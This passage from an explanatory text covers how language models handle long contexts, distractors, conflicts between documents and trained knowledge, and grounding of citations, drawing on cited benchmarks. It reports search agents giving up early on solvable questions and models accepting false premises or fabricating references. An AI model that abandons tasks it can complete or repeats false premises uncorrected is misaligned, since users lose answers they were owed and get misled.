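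Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, suggest that those four distractors may have caused most of the loss in accuracy. They filled contexts of 128,000 tokens with varying shares of strong distractors, using either one repeated filler passage or random Wikipedia passages for the rest. Accuracy dropped steeply as the share rose from 0 to 10% and only slowly after that. In one test, 58% of the total loss had occurred by the time the share reached 10%, whereas a steady decline would have produced only 10% of the loss by that point.

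The arithmetic of attention accounts for this shape. In simplified form, the share of attention that goes to the evidence is

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

where $s^*$ is the evidence's score for how well it matches what the model is looking for, and the $s_j$ are the scores of all the other tokens. Because the scores are exponents, a modest difference in score makes a large difference in weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues found that distractors scored on average 5.83 higher than the repeated filler, so each distractor token took about $e^{5.83} \approx 340$ times as much attention.

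If the competition from a context of pure filler is set at 1, the competition from a context made up entirely of strong distractors is 340. When strong distractors make up a tenth of the text and filler the rest, the competition is $0.1 \times 340 + 0.9 \times 1 \approx 35$. Replacing the first tenth of the filler with distractors therefore multiplies the competition by about 35, while replacing the other nine tenths adds only a further factor of about 10.

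A company that filters half of the distractors out of its search results may improve accuracy very little, because those that remain still dominate. Gao and colleagues tested this by shortening a context from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens, once by removing mainly strong distractors and once by removing mainly random passages. Accuracy improved about equally in both cases until about 47,000 tokens remained. Removing distractors helped more than removing random passages only at the end, when almost no distractors were left.

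Their experiment also complicates the claim that length is harmless. Accuracy rose when they removed random passages, even though the amount of strong distractor text stayed at roughly 26,000 tokens. If random passages competed as weakly as the repeated filler, the formula would predict almost no gain. Either ordinary unrelated text competes more than the filler does, or length has some effect of its own.

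When Liu replaced the neutral text with misleading statements in the same format, accuracy fell to 11–21%. Many of these statements gave the same river a different code. Nothing in the text showed which code was right, so even a careful human reader could only have guessed. Such a contradictory context is insufficient by the definition in the previous section. When the statements concerned other things, such as the secret code of the mountain, accuracy stayed at 97–100% in texts of up to about 2,000 tokens, so these distractors did almost no harm in this very simple task.

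### Weak resemblance between question and evidence

Chroma tested the effect of resemblance by writing eight versions of the needle for each question, some closer to the question's wording than others. It measured closeness by comparing the embeddings of the question and the needle. In short texts, the better models answered correctly even when the resemblance was weak. As the text grew, accuracy fell faster for the weaker matches. Since the models could make the connection in short texts, the difficulty was in making it among a lot of other material.

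Chroma's researchers designed this experiment partly because an earlier benchmark, NoLiMa, tested outside knowledge as well as the ability to match a question to a passage worded differently. In one NoLiMa question, the model must name the character who has been to Helsinki. The only clue is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, so the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. About 72% of NoLiMa's questions need such outside knowledge, so a model may answer wrongly because it lacks that knowledge, not because the text is long.

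Chroma gives no mechanism, but the attention formula suggests one. Distractors compete with the evidence and reduce its share of attention, while a weak resemblance between the question and the evidence lowers the evidence's score $s^*$. In a short text, fewer tokens compete for attention, so a low score may be enough.

### Giving up early in long searches

Searching the web can fill a model's context, just as a single long document can, because each query, page and piece of reasoning stays there while the model decides what to do next. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how such searches end. They tested four large open models, each with room for at least 200,000 tokens, on three sets of hard questions.

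The models often gave up, or gave a wrong answer after their reasoning expressed uncertainty, long before they reached their context limits. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require a lot of browsing, these two outcomes made up 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs and 53.4% of Qwen3.5-397B's. They became the most common outcomes in long runs, while confident wrong answers were more common in short ones.

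Question difficulty doesn't seem to fully explain the link between long contexts and failure, although harder questions take longer and are also more likely to fail. Xia and colleagues found the same pattern among failures on questions that the same model solved in at least 80% of its runs. Among runs of similar length, models also gave up or answered doubtfully more often when more of the steps were failed attempts, so failed attempts seem to discourage models from searching further. Telling the models to keep going barely helped, with GLM-4.7's rate on BrowseComp going from 58.2% to 57.8%.

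Giving up on a question that the model usually solves is over-abstention. A doubtful wrong answer is an error, but a milder one than a confident falsehood because the model has a reason to warn the user. The combined rate doesn't separate the two. Excess context can push a model in either direction, so its effect is hard to correct with an instruction to be more or less careful.

The doubts were also informative. Xia and colleagues ran each question eight times, discarded the runs in which the model gave up or gave a doubtful answer, and took a majority vote among the rest. For Qwen3.5-397B, average accuracy was 69.4% with this method and 64.9% with a vote over all eight runs.

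### Do larger windows make selection unnecessary?

Since recent models have room for the whole handbook, the company might decide to skip retrieval and paste everything in. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Everything the model might need fits in the context window.
2. The model answers as well from the whole collection as it would from the relevant pages alone.
3. The cost and delay of processing the whole collection for every question are acceptable.
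4. Therefore, selecting passages is unnecessary.

Premise 1 is true of the handbook but not of the web or a large company's full archive. It can also become false during a task as a search agent accumulates results.

Premise 2 is the most contested. It is probably close to true when the best models look up one clearly worded fact, given how small the position effects are and how little neutral text lowers accuracy. It is less plausible for questions that require combining information from several places. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, designed its long-context benchmark for such questions. On the late-2026 version, *AA-LCR v1.1*, which uses documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, Kimi K3 had the top score with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3%. Even the best model therefore missed about one question in nine, although the documents would fill at most a tenth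 of a million-token window. Some of those questions may be too hard for it even with only the relevant pages, so length may not account for all of the 11.3%.

Models also leave things out. On MLCR-AA, another Artificial Analysis benchmark, which uses long and fragmented medical records, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 98.9% on accuracy. The main score also requires complete responses, and one of the leading models reached only 61.1% on it. This suggests that current models seldom contradict a long record but often miss part of it. An employee who asks for "all the conditions" of her leave therefore has more reason to worry about a missing condition than a false one.

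Premise 3 depends on the budget. Five handbook pages are about 2,900 tokens, one-eightieth of the whole handbook, and the company pays for the input every time someone asks a question. Storing the processed text between questions can reduce this cost but doesn't remove it.

The argument does have a strong point in its favour, which is that selection can fail. If the search misses the right page, the model can't use it, whereas pasting in the whole handbook guarantees that the page is there. Suppose retrieval finds the right page with probability $r$, the model answers correctly with probability $s$ when it has that page among a few others, and with probability $w$ when it has the whole handbook. Ignoring correct answers from memory, selection gives more correct answers only if

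$$r \times s > w$$

With made-up values of $s = 98\%$ and $w = 93\%$, retrieval has to find the page about 95% of the time to break even. As models get better at long contexts, $w$ rises and retrieval has to find the page even more often. Larger windows don't make selection unnecessary, but a poor search tool can easily be worse than none.

### Ways of selecting, and what they lose

**Reranking** adds a second, more careful comparison after the initial search. The system might retrieve 50 passages quickly, score each against the question, and keep the best five. This can remove distractors, but it loses the answer if the right passage ranks below fifth. Gao and colleagues' results make the cut-off hard to choose, because a generous one lets in the few distractors that cause most of the harm, while a strict one is more likely to drop the evidence. They recommend putting precision ahead of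 completeness, which makes sense when one passage holds the answer but is riskier when the answer is spread over several.

**Trimming** deletes old material, usually the results of earlier searches. **Summarising** replaces it with a shorter account. Trimming loses any deleted material that turns out to matter later, and a summary can omit an exception or a date while still reading well.

**Fetching text only when needed** keeps documents out of the context until the model requests them. Some systems leave only a pointer, such as a file name, in the context. Others hand part of the task to a sub-agent, a separate run of a model that reads the documents and returns only its findings. The main model may fail to request a document it needs, and it can't easily detect what a sub-agent left out.

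Xia and colleagues compared seven such methods, and the table shows five of them. Accuracy is the average over their three question sets. The last two columns give Qwen3.5-397B's tool calls per question and the share of its runs that ended without an answer, both on BrowseComp.

| Method | Accuracy, Qwen3.5-397B | Accuracy, GLM-4.7 | Tool calls | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 54.4% | 51.8% | 21.7 | 0% |
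| Summarise at a length limit | 59.3% | 60.4% | 57.7 | 38.0% |
| Delete all results but the last at a length limit | 60.3% | 59.5% | 40.8 | 17.0% |
| Keep only results from the last three turns | 60.1% | 59.9% | 40.5 | 4.2% |
| Keep the last three turns and summarise | 62.9% | 60.2% | 46.8 | 17.6% |
| Sub-agents | 64.9% | 57.5% | 57.4 | 30.4% |

Every method helped both models, by about 5 to 10 points. Sub-agents worked best for Qwen, the stronger searcher, and worst for GLM. But the number of tool calls roughly doubled or tripled, so longer searching accounts for much of the gain. Xia and colleagues agree that a shorter context stops the model from giving up, and that the extra searching finds more answers. The shorter context also replaces many early endings with runs that hit the limit of 100 turns and return nothing. On the question set where the models rarely gave up, running the plain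 version several times did about as well with the same number of tool calls.

Shortening the context can also make agents less successful. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested agents on tasks of up to 32 steps in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about 36% when the agent kept its natural context and by about 50% when the researchers compressed it. Padding the context with extra text lowered success but didn't make it decline faster as the number of steps grew. The results may differ from those for web search because an agent can safely forget a failed query but not an intermediate result that later steps need.

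Du and colleagues offer a simpler method for a single long document. The model first copies out the relevant passages, then answers from those passages alone in a fresh run. With 26,250 tokens of unrelated essays in the prompt, this raised Mistral-7B's score on maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained less, improving from 68.4% to 72.4% on a set of document questions at 32,000 tokens. If the model misses a passage in the copying step, the second run cannot recover it.

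### The 400-page handbook

A leading model would probably find "16 weeks" in the full handbook when asked the employee's question. The greater danger is another page that seems to answer the same question. If the handbook includes an appendix with last year's rules, the context contains both 12 and 16 weeks, and only the dates show which one applies. The company should first remove outdated editions. It should also keep the date and section heading attached to every passage.

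Next, it could search by meaning as well as by keyword, so that "time off when the baby comes" finds the page on parental leave. It could then rerank the results and keep perhaps five whole pages. Whole pages are safer than 100-word fragments because they keep exceptions next to the rules they modify. The model should also be able to fetch more pages, because an employee who works part-time and is adopting a child may need three sections, and the best five matches could all come from one of them.

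Long conversations need similar care when they are trimmed. If the employee mentions early on that she is on a temporary contract, the system should keep that fact, but it can drop the parking rules she asked about later. Before choosing between retrieval and the full handbook, the company should test both on a hundred or so real questions and count how often the search finds the right page. If it finds the page only 80% of the time, pasting in all 400 pages will probably give more correct answers.

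## When the supplied text contradicts what the model has learned

Even if the search finds the right page, the text may contradict the model's parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) called this a knowledge conflict in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. People now use the term more widely, and three kinds of conflict matter for a system like the staff assistant.

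A document can conflict with memory, as when a page gives a new legal limit and the model learned the old one. Two documents can conflict with each other, as when the context contains both this year's handbook and last year's. And a question can rest on a false assumption. An employee who remembers last year's rule might ask how to split her 12 weeks of leave between spring and autumn, although she now gets 16. (The taxonomy in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also includes conflicts within memory, where a model gives different answers to different wordings of the same question.)

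Conflicting documents can both be true. *Who's Who* (2024) uses Wikipedia pages to build a set of questions about people who share a name. If three people have the same name, "When was he born?" can have three correct answers.

### Creating a conflict on purpose

To see which source a model follows, researchers need cases where the two sources give different, known answers. Longpre and colleagues started with questions that a model answered correctly from a passage. They replaced the answer throughout the passage with another of the same type, then asked again. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917 instead of on Germany. A model that answers "Taiwan" has followed the passage, and one that answers "Germany" has relied on memory. They summarised the results as a memorization ratio:

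$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies with the original answer and $p_s$ the share with the substitute. If 20 of 100 replies are "Germany", 50 are "Taiwan" and 30 are something else (made-up numbers), the ratio is 20/70, or about 0.29. The ratio leaves out the third group, which was often large in practice.

When passages were altered to contradict what the models had learned, models trained on a general set of questions still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and models trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. Larger models relied on memory more. Training on altered passages almost eliminated the problem, so developers could already change which source a model relied on. The models were small by today's standards, and some of the tests reused questions from their training.

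Two years later, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) found the opposite tendency. When given a single fluent passage written to support a false answer, models followed it about 96% of the time, according to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). Jeripity Venkata's explanation is that a passage with a swapped name still contains details that fit the original answer, while a passage written from scratch does not. This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata didn't test it directly, and the two studies also used different generations of models.

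A model could get a perfect score on a test with only false documents by ignoring them all. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) therefore also included cases where the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong. It used 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. When only the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o still gave the document's false answer 60.8% of the time, and Claude Opus 31.3%. The six models tested were much better at accepting corrections than at rejecting errors, and followed the document 79–90% of the time when only the document was right.

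### What makes a model follow the document

Wu and colleagues altered each fact by different amounts, multiplying doses by 0.1 to 10 and moving dates by up to a century. The further an altered value was from the truth, the less often models repeated it. For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine in agitated patients, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page, while the reference answer was 30 mg. With the page, it repeated the page's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but went back to 20 mg when it was 3 or 300 mg.

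So models filter out absurd errors better than modest ones, and human readers are also least likely to notice modest errors. For example, last year's figure of 12 weeks for parental leave may be outdated, but it is still plausible.

Models were also less likely to follow the document when they had been more confident in the answer they gave without it. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in that answer. A 10-point rise in that probability lowered the rate of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

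Jeripity Venkata tested the same idea on five newer models, using a subject's Wikipedia page views to estimate how well a model knows it. The 450 questions were mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each document was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. When the sentence simply preceded the question, four of the five models repeated the false answer at least 94% of the time, even for famous subjects.

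The results changed when the model had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. The table shows how often each model gave the document's false answer.

| Model | Document alone, famous subjects | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, famous subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
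| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to the earlier answer, which leads the model to draw on its own knowledge. But the prompt in that version also said "New source disagrees", so the warning may account for some of the effect. Reminding GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer in a single message hardly changed its behaviour. It then followed the false sentence about equally often whether it had originally got the question right (98.2%) or wrong (98.3%).

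How often a fact changes matters too. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that these traits predict resistance better than a fact's popularity does. This is unfortunate, because changing facts are the main reason to supply a document. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when measuring change by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry, but a film's director doesn't change, so those edits are probably a poor measure of whether the fact is stable.

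Telling the model which source to use made the biggest difference. Jeripity Venkata gave each model 100 of the questions twice, with different instructions. Every model gave the document's false answer in essentially every case when told to answer only from the document. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 6.1% of cases and DeepSeek V3 in 70.8%.

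Those percentages make the instruction look more effective than it was. They appear to leave out replies that matched neither the document's answer nor the model's own. The detailed results imply that about a third of Claude's replies and half of Gemini's fell into that group. Telling a model to ignore the document stops it from repeating the false answer, but doesn't give it knowledge it lacks.

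A more convincing document may also make the model less likely to follow the instruction. *Task Matters* (2025) distinguishes tasks that require the document from those that require the model's own knowledge. Jeripity Venkata reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on the second kind fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the context included a highly plausible contradiction.

Researchers have looked inside models for a mechanism that determines whether they use the supplied text or what they have learned. Some attention heads, the units that carry out attention, mostly pass on information from the text, while others mostly recall learned information. But *Memory vs. Context?* describes work showing that these heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Adjusting one head is therefore an unreliable way to make a model follow the supplied text, and for now builders have to rely mainly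 on instructions and training.

### False assumptions in questions

When a user's question contains a false assumption, there may be no document to check it against. The consumer group Which? asked several AI tools about ISAs (British tax-free savings accounts) and deliberately gave the annual allowance as £25,000 when it was £20,000. TechRound reports that neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure, and that their advice could have led someone to break the tax rules.

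Chatbots did better in a 2026 test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The test used questions built on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots.

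The difference may arise because the propaganda questions were largely about the false claim, while the ISA figure was a side detail in a request for advice. The employee's "How do I split my 12 weeks?" is closer to the ISA question. An assistant could give her an excellent explanation of how to split 12 weeks without telling her that she is entitled to four more.

### Outdated answers

Stale knowledge is parametric knowledge that was true when the model learned it but no longer is. In the Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*, a chatbot said that political parties had to declare donations above £7,500, although the threshold had risen to £11,180 the previous November. An old web page can cause the same mistake, so a wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model's memory or the document was out of date.

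The problem continued in 2025. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports that the assistants had trouble keeping up with the latest European leaders and the new pope.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, now tracks such errors over time. Its staff spent ten weeks asking leading chatbots the same questions every day, and in October 2026 it published the first results as Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, ranging from simple facts to disputed topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They scored five qualities:

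- factuality, including whether the answer represents the evidence correctly
- transparency about sources and uncertainty
- timeliness, including whether the model recognises that its knowledge may be old
- consistency over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility, such as balance on political questions

Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the central false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current, and the chatbots sometimes failed to identify a rule or an amount as new. Several answers also presented a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied across the UK. A handful were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

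The report used only 22 questions, so it is better for identifying kinds of failure than for estimating how common they are. Repeating the test daily is still valuable, because a single test on the Monday would have missed Sunday's error. The changes could come from the random choice of tokens, different search results or an update to the model, and a user can't tell which.

A separate Full Fact trial, which began in February 2026, examines what happens when a new document contradicts a model's earlier answer. Fact-checkers asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about false claims just before publishing articles on them, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in five months, many about fake or mislabelled images.

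Some models then corrected themselves by citing the new article. For example, every model that had been wrong about a fake photo of a broken Ryanair window identified it correctly after the article came out. But two Gemini models continued to describe an AI-generated picture of Earth as real. Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, but then wrongly said he wasn't the mayor of New York. Outdated knowledge is a likely cause, since he had taken office only that January.

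Google replied that Full Fact had used out-of-date models through a developer channel, and that Google's own website consistently debunked the claims when the company retested them. OpenAI said the test didn't reflect the ordinary ChatGPT experience. These objections limit what the trial shows about consumer apps, but they matter less for a company like the employee's, which would probably build its assistant through the same kind of developer channel.

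### Follow the document, or weigh it?

A company could tell its assistant always to follow the document. This policy works best when the model can't answer the question from memory and somebody keeps the document up to date. In ClashEval, a correct document raised GPT-4o's accuracy on recent news from 8.8% to 97.1%. The policy is also predictable, since anyone can read the document to check what the assistant should have answered.

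A policy of following the supplied text fails when the assistant is given last year's handbook, because it repeats the outdated "12 weeks". A check for sufficient context wouldn't catch the mistake, since a false document can still contain enough information to answer the question. On the open web, the policy would also make a model repeat jokes. Wu and colleagues mention Google's 2024 AI summary that told people to put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had found a satirical or mistaken page.

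The alternative is to have the model weigh the document against what it learned in training. This works best when the fact is well known and the document comes from an unknown source, but it fails when the document reflects a recent change. Suppose a company has just doubled its leave to 32 weeks and updated its handbook. That figure is far above what most employers in the training data offer, so the model may treat it as an error.

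Weighing the supplied text against what the model has learned wouldn't help the employee whose answer came from last year's handbook either. Twelve weeks is a normal figure, and the model has learned only what is generally normal, so it has nothing else to check the handbook against.

Whether trusting the document or trusting memory gives more correct answers depends on how often memory is right when the two disagree. Wu and colleagues had the system generate one answer with the document and one without, then keep whichever had the higher confidence relative to other answers generated the same way. For GPT-4o, this cut the rate of accepting a false document over a correct memory from about 61% to 21%, but raised the rate of keeping a wrong memory over a correct document from about 4% to 17%.

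If memory is right in a share $q$ of conflicts, then, counting only these two errors, weighing helps when

$$0.39\,q > 0.13\,(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must be above about 25%. The same calculation for the weaker Llama-3 gives about 52%. Memory was right in about half of the study's conflicts, and accuracy rose for both models. Llama-3's gain probably came from errors that this calculation leaves out, such as replies that matched neither source. In a well-kept staff handbook, memory would almost never be right, and the same method would do harm.

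### Reporting the disagreement

*Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) argues that existing methods for handling conflicts favour either the document or memory, whatever the case. A model can also tell the user that the sources disagree instead of choosing between them. This is clearly best when the user can settle the matter and the model can't. If two undated pages give 12 and 16 weeks, the employee can ask the personnel department, but only if the assistant tells her about both figures.

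It often helps to explain why the answers differ. They may be birthdays of two people with the same name, or rules from different parts of the UK. The conflict disappears once the reply says which person or place each answer applies to. This would have fixed the answers in Full Fact's test that applied one nation's rule to the whole UK.

But a model can report a conflict only if it notices it, and the experiments above give little evidence on how often it does. Jeripity Venkata's scoring searched each reply for a matching name, so it doesn't show how many replies repeated the false answer while expressing doubt. Reporting every disagreement would also create needless doubt, for example by telling an employee who has the current handbook page that other employers offer less.

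For the staff assistant, the company could put today's date in the system prompt and tell the model to answer from the newest dated edition. The model should mention an older figure only when the question relies on it. If an employee asks, "How do I split my 12 weeks?", the model should start by telling her that she has 16 weeks this year, not 12.

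## Grounding: when a source supports an answer

A claim is grounded when a source supports it. When the assistant replies "16 weeks" and cites a handbook page, the employee can open the page and check. Under a grounding requirement, every claim must have such a source. A company that applies this requirement needs to define "support", because some cases are borderline. Suppose the page reads "Employees are entitled to 16 weeks of parental leave" and the assistant tells the employee that she gets "about four months". Sixteen weeks is roughly 3.7 months, so colleagues might disagree about whether the page supports the answer.

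### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources, or AIS. Let $s$ be a statement, $t$ the time at which the system makes it, and $P$ the passages that the system identifies as its source. The statement meets the standard if an ordinary reader would probably agree with the sentence "According to $P$, $s$":

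$$\Pr\left[\text{a reader affirms "According to } P,\ s\text{"} \mid t\right] \ge \alpha$$

The evaluator chooses the threshold $\alpha$. If 90% of readers accept "about four months", the reply passes at a threshold of 0.8 but fails at 0.95.

The statement has to make sense on its own. Nobody can check "16" by itself, so the reader first uses the conversation to expand it into something like "An employee of this company is entitled to 16 weeks of parental leave". Raters therefore decide first whether they can understand the reply, and only then whether the source supports it. The definition includes the time $t$ because a phrase like "this year" refers to a different year in January than it did in December.

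A reply is grounded only if the source supports all of it. If the assistant replies "16 weeks at full pay" and the page doesn't mention pay, the reply isn't grounded, even though the number of weeks is right. Many automatic tests split a reply into small claims so that one unsupported detail doesn't keep the supported ones from counting.

AIS is looser than strict logic, since an ordinary reader can use common knowledge, for example that 16 weeks is longer than three months. It also differs from sufficient context, which doesn't depend on any particular answer. And AIS leaves out truth. "According to last year's handbook, employees get 12 weeks" is a correct sentence, although employees now get 16. (It also leaves out whether the model used the page to produce the claim. That is citation faithfulness, a separate property.)

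### Three grounding requirements

Builders usually write a grounding requirement into the system prompt. Three common versions differ a lot in what they rule out.

| Requirement | What it forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only from the supplied documents | Any claim that the documents don't support, even a true one | Repeating a mistake in the documents, or answering without showing where the answer is |
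| Cite a source for every claim | Any claim without a citation | Using sources from anywhere, including poor or outdated ones |
| Search when unsure | Answering from memory despite doubts | Answering from memory, with no source, when confident |

Under the documents-only rule, the assistant can't tell the employee whether 16 weeks is more than the law requires, unless the handbook covers the law. The model may well be able to give the legal minimum from its training, but it has to decline. This is annoying, but it lets the company correct the assistant's answers by correcting the documents.

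Stating this rule in the prompt makes a big difference, according to a small test in Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff*. In September 2026 this marketplace for AI agents' services asked 16 models for details that were missing from web pages. Each page contained a decoy, such as the date of the last update when the question was about the publication date. The models filled in the missing detail 70.7% of the time, but 20.2% of the time when the prompt told them to enter "null" for anything not on the page and not to guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 errors on 36 pages to one, and Solar Pro 4 from 35 to 19.

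Each model had only one run, so small differences between models mean little. The added instruction both restricted the models to the page and let them leave a field blank, and the test can't separate the effects of these two changes. The decoys still illustrate the definition of support well. A model that gives the update date as the publication date has copied a date that is on the page, but the page doesn't support the claim that the article was published then.

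Under a rule to cite every claim, the assistant can answer the question about the law if it can cite the statute. However, a model can appear to comply by attaching any citation. If it has no documents and no search tool, it can only write references from memory, and some may not exist. So the rule is of little use unless somebody checks the citations.

A rule that tells a model to search when unsure affects what it does before answering but sets no condition on the answer itself. The rule saves time and money by letting the model skip the search on questions it is sure about, such as the capital of Australia. But it works only if the model is unsure when it would be wrong. A model that learned last year's tax allowance may confidently give the old figure without searching.

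If the assistant has no document, it must abstain under the documents-only rule. Under the citation rule, it must find a source to cite or abstain. Under the search rule, it may find a source, abstain, or answer without one. A staff assistant could reasonably combine the two stricter rules by answering only from the handbook and citing the page, but that would be far too restrictive for general questions.

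### From "grounded" to "true"

People often treat a cited answer as a correct one. Spelled out, the inference needs four premises:

1. The source is right.
2. The source is still current.
3. The passage has the same meaning in its full context as it has on its own.
4. The claim follows from the passage.
5. Therefore, the claim is true.

The inference is valid, so the conclusion is true if the premises are. But checking whether the source supports the answer tests premise 4 directly, premise 3 only in part, and the other two not at all.

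Whether the source is right depends on what kind of source it is. A staff handbook partly creates the facts it states, because the employee gets 16 weeks as a result of the company adopting that page as its policy. The page is therefore almost certainly right unless it has a typo or conflicts with the law. A web page about someone else's policy only describes that policy, so it can more easily be wrong. A source can also fully support a claim that nobody should act on, as a joke about putting glue on pizza does.

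A source can be right when it is written and wrong later, like last year's handbook. Lawyers face this problem constantly. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked AI legal research tools about American law. One tool, Lexis+ AI, applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion restrictions from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. *Casey* did set that standard, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

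Premise 3 fails when a sentence is read out of context. The handbook might say that employees get 16 weeks and, a paragraph later, that this applies after one year of service. The first sentence supports "you get 16 weeks", but the page as a whole doesn't support it for someone who joined in May. Court opinions are especially risky because judges describe arguments they are about to reject. Magesh and colleagues found that the tools sometimes mistook a party's argument for the court's ruling. A checker can catch many of these cases by taking $P$ to be the whole page or opinion instead of one sentence.

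Even if each of the four premises has a 95% chance of holding when the earlier ones hold, all four hold only about 81% of the time. The claim is true somewhat more often, because it can be right by luck when a premise fails.

An answer can therefore be supported by its source but false, or true but unsupported. In each cell below, the assistant answers the employee's question, and the correct answer is 16 weeks.

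| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "16 weeks", citing this year's leave page | "12 weeks", citing last year's handbook |
| **Unsupported** | "16 weeks", citing the page on how to apply, which gives no number | "18 weeks", citing the page on how to apply |

A test of accuracy alone would pass both answers in the "true" column, and a test of support alone both in the "supported" row. "12 weeks" with a working citation would mislead the employee, and she'd probably be more confident in it than in an answer without one. An unsupported "16 weeks" does her no harm this time, but she can't confirm the number on the cited page, and the next unsupported answer may be "18 weeks".

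The citation still helps her with "12 weeks" if the page is dated, because she can then see that the handbook is last year's. She could not have learned that from the number alone.

### HalluHard

Researchers can measure how often premise 4 fails. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this with 950 starting questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The questions are deliberately difficult. For example, half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

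Another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. In the three fields other than programming, every question comes with an instruction to cite sources next to the claims that rely on them. An automatic judge then picks out the cited claims, takes up to five from each reply and makes two checks:

- **Reference.** Does the cited work exist, and do the details of the citation match it?
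- **Content.** Does the cited work support the claim?

The judge searches the web and reads the full sources, including PDFs. SAFE, an earlier and widely used judge, used only the snippets in search results. The full text matters in one of the benchmark's examples, where a model describes SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual questions, as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation is correct, but the cited paper requires questions whose answers do *not* change over time, so the claim is wrong.

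Programming replies rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented packages, imports and functions, and fails the whole reply if it finds one.

Fan and colleagues call all these failures hallucinations, but a failed claim in the three cited fields is unsupported and might still be true. They don't report how many of these claims were true. To limit costs, they ran 100 of the 250 questions in each cited field and all 200 in programming. The table gives the failure rates for the two models they tested both with and without web search.

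| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

*Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, HalluHard's project website, states that both models fail about 30% of the time with search, but this is true only of Opus.

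Search halved the average for Opus, almost entirely because of research and medicine. It helped less in law and did not clearly help in programming. For GPT-5.2, search helped a lot in programming but not in law. The small increases for Opus in programming and GPT-5.2 in law could easily be chance, so they don't show that search made the models worse. Still, it would be wrong to expect search to help equally in every field.

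The 60% figure reflects a difficult task and strict grading, not how often Opus makes false statements in ordinary conversation. Without search, the model had to recall obscure papers and guidelines from memory and cite them precisely. The grading instructions for legal claims fail a reference for a wrong year or page number, even if it's obvious which case the model meant, and count partial support as no support.

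The measure is lenient in that it doesn't count false statements without a citation, because the judge extracts only cited claims. The rate also doesn't reward detail. Fan and colleagues argue that sampling the same number of claims from each reply keeps models comparable, but a reply with five vague claims may still score better than one with thirty precise ones.

All of these models date from late 2025 or earlier. Bigger and newer models in the same family failed less often. Without search or extended reasoning, GPT-5 failed 71.8% of the time and GPT-5.2 failed 58.8%. Today's leading models would probably fail even less often.

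### Real references, unsupported claims

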